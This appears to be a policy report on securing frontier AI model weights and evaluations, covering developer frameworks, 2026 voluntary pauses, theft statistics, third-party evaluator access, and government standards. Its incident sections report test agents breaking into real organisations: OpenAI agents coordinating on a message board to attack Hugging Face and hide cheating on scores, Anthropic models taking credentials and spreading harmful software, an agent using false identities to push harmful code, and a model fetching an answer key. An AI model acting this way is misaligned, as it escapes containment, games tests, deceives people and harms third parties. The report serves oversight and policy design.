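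Williams and Freund were at first hostile to Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, but came to think it defensible. Had Anthropic kept the commitment, it could have honoured it and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own models added little risk. They would rather a company drop a promise it would not keep and explain why. They also report that the old design was flawed because it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive measures. Their main worry is that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new public reports that came with them.

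Two months after Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind, by contrast, raised its recommended security level for misuse risks from SL2 to SL2+. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by another member of GovAI, welcomes the higher standard but notes that the framework doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### What developers have done

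The public estimates put most frontier developers at SL3 or a little below. These are informed guesses, but they are consistent with what the companies say about themselves. Google DeepMind recommends SL2+ for the misuse capabilities it expects first, but adds that its actual security may often exceed the recommended levels. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's version 3.0, stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken and said that SL5 was not currently possible.

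Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities*. They conclude that AI companies face threats from states that no company can handle alone. As the paper discloses, three of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations. Still, no source reviewed here claims that a frontier developer has reached SL4. Estimates of developers' current security would have to be about a whole level too low for today's weights to be safe from a state-sponsored hacking group.

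The known breaches are fewer and milder than those estimates might suggest. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counts apparently began with outsiders who had received the files from the companies. In 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied employees' discussions of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public. Also in 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. Neither the OpenAI nor the Google case involved weights, which fits the point that research methods are harder to guard than a file of several terabytes.

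### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence for voluntary restraint comes from August and September 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, says the company slowed down to strengthen its safeguards and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold. New monitoring, now compulsory for OpenAI's most capable training runs, adds about 20 percent to the computing they need.

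Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had similarly halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused the training of its latest models.

No law required any of this. A developer that cared only about staying ahead would not have paused while its rivals could continue, so the pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic view of developers' incentives. They also suggest that the frameworks can affect decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, and OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had reached that level.

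The pauses are weaker evidence about security against thieves, because they dealt mainly with monitoring and containing the models themselves. OpenAI's August pause also followed a break-in at another company, at a time when, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes, frontier developers faced growing scrutiny. A theft of weights might not create such pressure, because the public might never hear of it. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again. The evidence would be stronger if a developer accepted a costly delay to improve the protection of weights, even though it had suffered no embarrassing incident and its rivals kept going.

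### What outsiders can check

Most public information about developers' security comes from the developers themselves. Every three to six months, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report that describes its protections and explains why it considers the remaining risk justified. This is more than most companies offer. But Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out, so Williams and Freund say it will "effectively be grading its own homework".

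Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company, can also ask for a review. A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures led to good security.

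Employees are another check. Anthropic promises to show the complete report to at least 200 of them, to accept anonymous complaints, and not to use contracts that stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Before July 2026 it had promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. Showing the report to fewer people makes the secrets in it harder to steal, but also leaves fewer people who could notice a misleading claim.

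Developers have a good reason not to publish a full account of their defences, because it would help an attacker choose where to strike. An auditor could avoid this problem by seeing the details in confidence and publishing only a verdict. However, the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues list protocols for auditing AI companies among the field's most important unfinished tasks. They rank a trusted system for sharing incident reports even higher. Such reports are not routine now. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, says that OpenAI has declined to share security incidents in the past.

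### Why few known thefts prove little

Defenders of the status quo can point out that nobody has publicly shown that a thief copied a leading closed model from its developer's servers. A simple calculation shows how little this proves. Suppose each developer has the same chance *p* of losing its weights in any year, and that one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of seeing no theft in *n* developer-years is then

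*(1 − p)ⁿ*.

Five developers watched for two years make ten developer-years. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, look for the value of *p* at which the record would have had only a 5 percent chance of staying clean. This is the usual 95 percent confidence limit:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*.

After ten developer-years without a theft, the yearly risk could still be as high as about 26 percent, and after 30, as high as about 10 percent. These limits assume that every theft becomes public, and they would be higher if only some did.

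| Share of thefts that become public | Highest plausible yearly risk after 10 clean developer-years | After 30 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26% | 10% |
| Half | 52% | 19% |
| One in four | No limit | 38% |

In the last row, even if every developer lost its weights every year, the chance of ten years with no known losses would still be about 6 percent, just above the 5 percent cut-off.

The example developer, with its 7.7 percent yearly risk of theft, has about a 45 percent chance of going ten years without one. At the 2.4 percent risk that would be best for society, its chance would be 78 percent. A decade without a theft is therefore weak evidence that a developer has the better security, since that security makes it less than twice as likely. It would be evidence against complete neglect, because a developer that spent nothing extra would have only a 3 percent chance of avoiding theft for that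 long.

Even if every theft became public, it would take more than 120 developer-years without a theft to show, with the same confidence, that the risk was as low as society would want in the example. With five developers, that would take more than 24 years.

Real conditions are less favourable than the formula assumes. The risk is unlikely to stay constant, because the weights are becoming more valuable. Bengio and colleagues also report that groups associated with states already use AI tools in cyber operations. Developers are not independent either, because one new hacking technique could work against several of them. The record may also include a theft. If one of the leaks that RAND lists counts as one, the limit for 30 developer-years rises from about 10 to about 15 percent.

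A single theft would be almost as hard to interpret. If ten developers each had the low 2.4 percent risk, a theft would still happen about every four years. A government that switched to mandatory rules after the first theft, or abandoned them after the next, would be reacting largely to chance. It would learn more from having experts try to break in, which can reveal a weakness before a thief uses it.

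### Typical failures and their signs

A developer can move a threshold when its models get close to it, as the timing of one change at Anthropic suggests. One of the company's thresholds was a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher there. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company decided on 10 February 2026 that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but said that this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

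The old threshold required a written case about the danger of models pursuing goals of their own, so abandoning it didn't directly weaken the protection of weights. The new threshold matters more for theft because it is one of the triggers for the SL4 recommendation. Anthropic has since revised the new threshold's wording twice. Under the July 2026 text, a model doesn't meet the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. A thief could still use that model to speed up research.

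Anthropic says that the threshold has proved difficult to define, which is believable. A reader can tell whether a new definition is an honest correction or a retreat by applying it and the old one to the same model. If the old definition would soon have required action and the new one does not, the developer has weakened its promise, whatever its reasons.

Developers can also keep the name of a standard while narrowing what it covers. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a released model into answering than to steal its weights. These are reasons to accept the gap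 in protection, but the gap remains. Someone who assumed that ASL-3 meant SL3 in RAND's scheme, which should hold off a disgruntled employee, could have missed it.

In a smaller case, Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. A regulator might have agreed to the extension, but under the status quo Anthropic could set its own new deadline after missing the old one.

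Outsiders know about these changes because Anthropic publishes its old policies and lists the differences. A developer that promises only "appropriate" security never has to revise its wording. Counting revisions would therefore penalise companies that made clear promises. A fairer test of each framework is whether an outsider with full access could tell whether the developer had broken it.

Finally, developers may protect models less while using them only inside the company. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and the newest unreleased model may be the most valuable. The Next Web reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped in July. Google DeepMind applies its security levels to the weights of both released and unreleased models, but it requires safeguards against misuse only for external use.

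The signs of this failure are a framework whose protections begin on the day of release, or a long gap between a model's first internal use and the first published account of its risks. Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days, but that period starts only when it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already reported, either from automated research or from acting against the company's intentions.

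## Protecting evaluations as well as weights

Developers often test unreleased models with their usual safeguards switched off. A rule that covered only the weights would miss much of what can go wrong. In 2026, models from at least four developers attacked real organisations during security tests, and none of the published accounts describes a theft of weights.

### What can fail in an evaluation

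Test material includes the questions, the answers and the scoring method. If it leaks, a developer could train a model to pass a programming test or to fail a test of weapons knowledge. This would mislead people who rely on the score, such as customers and regulators. A model can also find the answers itself. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fetched an answer key from a public website instead of solving the tasks. The incident harmed nobody, but the score did not measure the model's ability to solve the tasks.

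Test results may describe how a model could help with an attack and which requests get past its safeguards. They could guide thieves, and they could help criminals use a model already on sale to harm others. But the public also has an interest in knowing what models can do. A sensible rule would let testers publish their conclusions and withhold details an attacker could use.

Thieves could also exploit the accounts of outside evaluators. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe a case from August 2025 in which thieves stole the login tokens of a chatbot that businesses had connected to their customer databases. The thieves then used the tokens to copy large volumes of the businesses' data. Model weights stolen this way through an evaluator would harm the public as much as weights stolen by any other route.

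The test environment is the set of computers on which a model runs during a test. If it doesn't confine the model, an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) can reach real systems. It can then harm people who never agreed to the test and may not know it took place.

### How much an evaluator should see

A paper by Hurel and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, distinguishes three levels of access. Google supported the work, and 39 experts advised on it.

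| Depth of access | What the evaluator can do and find | What it exposes | Some of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box (AL1) | Ask questions and read the answers, which reveals basic weaknesses | Ways round the safeguards; enough answers to train an imitation of the model | Accounts that cover only the agreed test and expire automatically; review of the questions asked; a ban on collecting answers to train other models |
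| Grey-box (AL2) | Also see the probability the model gives each word, and retrain it on chosen examples, which gives a better picture of what it can do | Safety training, which retraining can remove; details of the developer's methods | Retraining only in a sealed environment; vetting of evaluators; rules for storing and destroying records |
| White-box (AL3) | Also inspect the weights, training data and design, which probably gives the most accurate assessment | The weights themselves and the methods behind them | Access only through secure hardware that prevents copying; staff screening; logs of every session |

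An evaluator with black-box access can show that a model gave a dangerous answer but may misjudge the cause. It can also try only a limited number of questions, so it may find no dangerous answers only because it asked the wrong ones. Deeper access reduces both problems but makes theft or leaks more damaging.

RUSI's access-risk matrix rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to the main security risks. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where RUSI considered the combination not applicable.

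| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Theft of methods | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
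| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model the most dangerous kind of access overall. They see the least risk in querying the model and viewing evaluation data, but neither is safe. A developer that gave evaluators only shallow access would still need safeguards, and the evaluation would be weaker.

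The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They describe how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is, so readers can't convert them directly into an expected loss. The paper also leaves out government evaluators, and it doesn't cover attacks that a model carries out without human direction, the main danger to emerge in the months after its publication in May 2026.

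A calculation for the example developer shows who has reason to pay for safeguards. Suppose it gives three outside evaluators deep access, and each adds a 1 percent yearly chance of theft through its staff or accounts. If these risks are independent of one another and of the developer's own 7.7 percent risk (7.75 before rounding down), the total is

*1 − (1 − 0.0775)(1 − 0.01)³ ≈ 0.105*, or 10.5 percent.

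The extra risk costs the developer about $137 million a year in expected losses and society about $1,370 million. If safeguards cut the risk from each evaluator to 0.1 percent, these losses fall to about $14 million and $138 million. The safeguards are therefore worth ten times as much to society as to the developer, which would pay for them only if they cost less than the roughly $123 million a year they save it.

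The developer could also refuse access altogether. It would then avoid the whole 137 and any unwelcome findings, but society would suffer any harm the evaluators might have prevented. Because refusing does improve security, outsiders can't easily tell a cautious developer from one with something to hide. The EU's code of practice for AI developers doesn't settle the matter. It provides for evaluators to have "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues point out that people disagree about what that means.

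### The incidents of 2026

The incidents differed in who ran the test and who noticed the problem. Irregular, the security-testing company, appears in three rows of the table.

| Test | Who was responsible for containment | Who noticed | Time until public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, the victim | 10 days from the break-in until OpenAI came forward |
| Anthropic, from April | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic, in a later review | At least three months for the earliest case |
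| Meta | Irregular ran the environment for Meta | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google, May | Irregular ran the test | Unclear | Months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | The institute | Its own security team | Two weeks or less |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had early warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, and also saw agents leaving one another messages on an improvised message board. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation into a related problem, but the people leading it didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI fixed the faults it had found and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to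 act on.

The main attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

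OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't use it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July, which excludes both the warnings in May and OpenAI's response after the attack. Their review still corrected OpenAI's first statement, which said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions (OpenAI, 2026). METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could hide their cheating. About 700 of some 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. A regulator that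 relied on OpenAI's first statement would have misunderstood both the purpose and the scale of the attack.

#### Anthropic and the other cases involving Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says the review began on 23 July and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day, it had found that three of its models had broken into three organisations. It notified Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

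In the most serious case, a model took login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company the model was not targeting. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it identified its target as real, whereas an older one carried on. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents.

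Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but the test computers were online. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it were solely responsible. That is a good attitude, but the public hasn't seen the contracts, so it can't tell who had promised to check the connection.

Anthropic found the attacks in only six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding any of them. Spot checks are therefore unlikely to find rare escapes, so a rule would need to require automatic monitoring of every run.

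Irregular also ran the environment in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a company that Meta has not named. Meta confirmed the attack and blamed a misconfiguration by its evaluator, but by mid-August it had not published a full report. On 4 August, OpenAI reported another incident at Irregular, involving its own models. Willison (2026) also notes that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test by Irregular. Google confirmed this only months later. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests and won't restore it until it has a new way of containing them.

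#### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar failure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious attempt, an agent created false identities to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

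AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, so this was not an escape. AISI hadn't told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on the 28th. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour, but AISI acknowledges it had no system for watching the tests as they ran.

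#### Whether any rule required disclosure

None of the published accounts mentions a law that required the developer or AISI to go public. In the United States, the federal scheme for reviewing models before release is voluntary. In October 2026, the British government was still considering how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It may use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, for this purpose. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to reveal that its agents had breached the country's Medicare systems. Britain's AI minister warned that a similar attack on the UK was "likely, if not inevitable", according to Woollacott's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026).

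### Who gains from a risky test

Realistic tests are useful because a model that can't reach the internet or refuses to hack may seem less dangerous than it is. But giving a model internet access and removing its refusals also makes an escape more likely. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked computer systems during this kind of test. The tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. But testers who kept all those protections in place would learn less about what a thief could do after removing them.

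Other precautions have few drawbacks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Giving agents an acceptable way to abandon an impossible task might have removed much of the pressure to cheat. AISI also found that faulty instructions had sometimes made its test harder than intended. Correcting such mistakes needn't make a test less realistic.

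Developers also have an incentive to put speed ahead of security. OpenAI said that its new controls would slow research, whereas much of the damage from an escape falls on others. Liability can't correct this incentive if the victims never learn that they were attacked. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's case probably wouldn't have known if Anthropic hadn't told them.

A developer also gains from favourable results and often chooses and pays the evaluator, so an evaluator that reports unfavourable results risks losing work. However, an evaluator also damages its reputation if it lets models attack third parties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all clients of the evaluator Irregular. There is no evidence that Irregular softened any findings. Several developers' dependence on the same contractor is a more immediate problem, because a single mistake can affect them all.

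The legal news service Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected the disclosures were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were. If developers do gain attention this way, they have some reason to be open. The record of voluntary disclosure is mixed. OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to look for similar cases and publish them within ten days. But Anthropic had not found attacks dating back to April until that search, and Google took months to confirm its own case.

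AISI has no commercial product or competitors, but it still gave powerful agents too much freedom. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Commercial pressure is therefore only part of the problem, and a government that takes over testing must apply the same rules to its own staff.

### Duties for a rule on evaluations

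Under any of the four options, a government can ask who has each of the following duties, who checks that they fulfil it, and what happens if they don't.

- Containment: one named organisation answers for each test, even if a contractor runs it. Before the test, it checks what the model can reach, and it justifies any internet access again for each new generation of models. During the test, it monitors every run and keeps someone on call who can stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
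- Custody of test material and results: whoever holds unpublished questions, answers and detailed results records who has seen them. They keep answers away from the model and from the people who train it. If a test leaks, they tell everyone who relies on its scores and replace it.
- Vetting of evaluators: every evaluator, including a public body, passes a security assessment before it gets access. It receives only the access that the test requires and loses it automatically afterwards. A developer that refuses this access must give its reasons to someone who can overrule it.
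- Incident reporting: the responsible organisation warns victims immediately and informs a designated authority by a fixed deadline. The clock starts at the first sign of trouble, so an ignored warning counts against the organisation. Near misses count as incidents, and the organisation keeps its logs for outside investigators, who decide for themselves which dates to examine.

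## Self-regulation to a government standard

A government that doubts developers' promises can write a security standard and leave them free to adopt it. This usually requires no new law, so the government can act quickly and correct its mistakes easily. It chooses which threats the standard covers and gives developers reasons to adopt it. Developers then declare that they meet the standard, and someone may check their claims.

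### Choosing the threats

The government must decide which attackers the standard should stop. Many developers could adopt an SL2 standard immediately without changing much. An SL4 standard, aimed at state-sponsored hackers, would require stronger security than any developer is known to have achieved.

Mitch and colleagues sketch a scheme called SecureAI, under which developers would need an authorisation before US federal agencies could use their models. The scheme would set several levels of protection, and the level required would depend on what the agencies used the models for.

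| Impact if someone tampers with the model | Example of the data it handles | Protection required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel or financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement or critical infrastructure data | SL4 |
| High | Secret intelligence, military decisions | SL5 |

These tiers suit a government that worries about sabotage of the models it relies on. They are less suited to protecting against theft, because the harm a thief can do with stolen weights depends on what the model can do. A model that sorts job applications for one agency may have the same weights as one that analyses intelligence for another. The top tier also requires SL5, which may not be achievable for any model connected to the internet. An agency could run its own copy on an isolated network, but thieves could still target the developer's commercial copy.

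If the aim is to prevent theft, the required security level should depend on the model's most dangerous capability and apply to every copy. The government must also decide whether the standard covers evaluations as well as weights.

### Writing the standard

The natural author of a US standard is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already publishes SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls. Mitch and colleagues compared RAND's 126 measures for SL2 to SL4 with this catalogue and four other sets of guidance. They found no explicit standard for several critical measures, including limits on outgoing data, monitoring of how staff and software interact with the weights, and regular attempts by testers to steal the weights. They also found none for confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it, so a developer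 could follow all the existing guidance and still lack these defences.

NIST normally publishes drafts and consults companies and academics, which makes its standards more widely accepted but takes time. It has started a pilot project to produce early drafts faster. Mitch and colleagues warn that working faster could lock in a method before experts know which one works best. This risk is greatest for new measures such as confidential computing, which as of 2025 nobody had deployed at the scale of frontier training. A government could publish interim guidance on new measures and reserve the formal standard for established ones.

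Britain published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification a few months later. Both set a security baseline for many kinds of AI system, from a shop's chatbot to a frontier model. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting SP 800-53 to particular uses of AI through selections of controls that it calls overlays.

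| Text or programme | What it is | How far it reaches weights |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | General catalogue of security controls | Covers the computers that hold weights, but lacks several measures specific to weights |
| NIST's AI overlays | Controls from the catalogue, adapted to AI users and developers | Could fill some gaps, depending on which controls NIST adds |
| UK code of practice | 13 voluntary principles | Proportionate protection for confidential weights, with no security level or named attacker |
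| ETSI specification | A more formal version of the UK code | Much the same |
| UK research on secure AI infrastructure | Research and pilots, with no requirements | Aims directly at preventing theft |

The British research programme brings together the science and technology ministry, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information, lists topics including hardware that limits the copying of weights, better monitoring of the links between AI chips, and controlled connections between networks with different levels of trust. Officials also asked which measures developers could add to existing data centres and which they would have to build in from the start. This matters for a standard because a developer is unlikely to volunteer to rebuild a data centre it has just finished.

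The call also asked who would buy better protection, so officials did not take commercial demand for granted.

### Giving developers a reason to adopt it

Government contracts are the most obvious reward for meeting the standard. The SecureAI scheme would start with a memo from the White House budget office, followed by a clause in federal purchasing rules. The office that runs FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, would administer it. Mitch and colleagues think this would be quicker than legislation. However, a developer can decline the contracts if the requirements cost more than they are worth.

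Federal agencies can already use several frontier models through approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues note that developers therefore do not have to apply the full set of federal security controls to their own development environments. A purchasing rule would need to cover both the approved cloud and the developer's training systems, because the cloud may protect one copy of the weights well while another sits on a less secure training system.

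The government can also offer help that developers can't easily buy:

- Threat intelligence. Spy agencies may know which states want a particular model. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical detail that companies can get themselves, and too few broad assessments that would help executives decide what to spend. Agencies could give some staff security clearances, or strip out the secret sources and send developers only the warning.
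- Attack testing. Government testers can imitate a foreign intelligence service using classified knowledge of its methods, and they can take their time. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network in a test, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three.
- Staff vetting. The government already screens some private employees, such as transport workers. It could do the same for people with access to weights, both before a developer hires them and afterwards.

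Making this help conditional on the standard would give developers another reason to adopt it, but would leave those with the weakest security without warnings of an attack. Stolen weights harm the public just as much when they come from a developer outside the scheme. It makes sense to warn every developer and reserve contracts for those that comply.

More information does not always help. Mitch and colleagues describe government information-sharing platforms that companies hardly used, and warnings that were too numerous or complicated to act on. They recommend starting with a meeting where developers explain what they need, and giving developers a single agency to deal with.

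### Attestation and checks

The cheapest form of verification is attestation, in which a developer signs a statement that it meets the standard. Attestation needs no inspectors and exposes no secrets. But the government has only the developer's word, and the developer may overestimate its own security.

SecureAI would go further. Officials would first set the impact level. The developer would then choose an accredited auditor to test its security, though an auditor that was too lenient could lose its accreditation if officials noticed. Next, the developer would submit a detailed security plan. If officials approved it, they would grant an authorisation for a fixed period, such as two years, during which the developer would have to scan for weaknesses, report incidents and undergo further audits. A developer that fell short would have to correct the problem by a deadline or lose its authorisation.

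As more cloud companies applied to FedRAMP, authorisations fell behind, and some federal agencies used uncertified services instead of waiting. There are far fewer frontier developers than cloud companies, but SecureAI would require a new assessment after every major model update, so developers that release several models a year could still create a backlog. Agencies that wanted the newest model would again be tempted to use it before it was certified. Assessing each developer's systems once, and then rechecking only what a new model changes, would reduce the work.

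### What a false claim is worth

The example developer spends $287 million a year on security when left alone, while society would want it to spend $1,125 million. Suppose the government writes a standard that costs $1,125 million a year to meet. A developer that claims to meet it but still spends $287 million saves about $573 million a year, after allowing for its own higher risk of theft.

Now suppose federal contracts worth 700 a year in profit are open only to developers that claim to meet the standard. The table shows each choice's yearly gain compared with staying out. In the last two columns, the government catches one false claim in four and cancels that developer's contracts for the year.

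| Choice | No checks | One in four caught, no fine | One in four caught, fine of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt the standard and meet it | 127 | 127 | 127 |
| Claim to meet it and spend 287 | 700 | 525 | 25 |

Without checks, the contracts reward the claim and do nothing for security. Losing them is too mild a penalty when the government rarely catches anyone. In general, if *q* is the chance of getting caught, *B* the value of the contracts and *F* the fine, honesty pays only if

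*q(B + F) > 573*.

If the government caught one in four false claims, the fine would have to exceed about 1,590. With no fine, the government would have to catch more than four in five. Making the contracts more valuable would strengthen the incentive to be honest only if somebody checks, because *B* has no effect when *q* is zero.

Practical help doesn't have this weakness, because a developer gains nothing by pretending to have received it. If threat intelligence and attack tests made each dollar of security spending twice as productive (*a* = 0.02), the developer would cut its spending from 287 to 224, but its risk of theft would still fall from 7.7 to 5.5 percent, and expected harm to outsiders would fall by about 1,020 a year. The doubling is an invented figure, but the example shows why a government might offer help even if it had no standard.

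### The precedent of US defence contractors

The US Department of Defense has already tried attestation for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of weapons. A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, required them to follow a federal cybersecurity standard, NIST SP 800-171. The department gave them until the end of 2017 to meet the standard's 110 requirements and largely took their word that they had.

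In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found, according to Mitch and colleagues, that they had not consistently put the required measures in place. Some lacked multifactor login, which is part of RAND's lowest security level. Others handled known software vulnerabilities poorly or failed to protect the sensitive information itself.

In one later case, the defence contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 points on a scale from −203 to 110, but a consultant it hired to check the score put it at −142. The company did not correct its official score until almost a year later, after the government had demanded documents. In March 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle the case, which a whistleblower had started.

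The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment to remain eligible for contracts. It issued the main rule in October 2024, more than five years after the audit. Under the timetable it set in 2025, the first phase relies mainly on self-assessment, and broader requirements for outside certification begin on 10 November 2026.

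The contractors are the closest parallel to AI developers under a voluntary government standard. They chose to seek government business, certified their own compliance and could lose contracts or face lawsuits if they lied, yet many still failed to meet the standard. Officials also found widespread failures under HIPAA, the health-privacy law, when they began to audit a sample of organisations that had previously assessed themselves.

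In some ways, attestation suits frontier developers better than most of these organisations. Many defence contractors are small, and firms with fewer than 50 employees told researchers that they struggled with the cost and complexity of the rules. Some gave up defence work. OpenAI or Google can't plausibly claim to lack money or engineers. But the contractors were following an established standard made up largely of familiar measures, while AI developers would be attesting to measures that nobody has fully defined. This leaves more room for honest mistakes and for developers to interpret the measures in their own favour.

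There are also far fewer frontier developers than defence contractors, which makes outside checks much easier. A government could send a team to each developer every year, which it can't do for every contractor. So there is little reason to start with attestation alone and wait five years for the result.

### Executive Order 14409

The United States set up a different kind of voluntary scheme in June 2026. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, which, according to a Mondaq legal commentary, is why the administration changed its mind about early involvement.

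The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier plan. The order explicitly gives no power to require a licence or approval before release.

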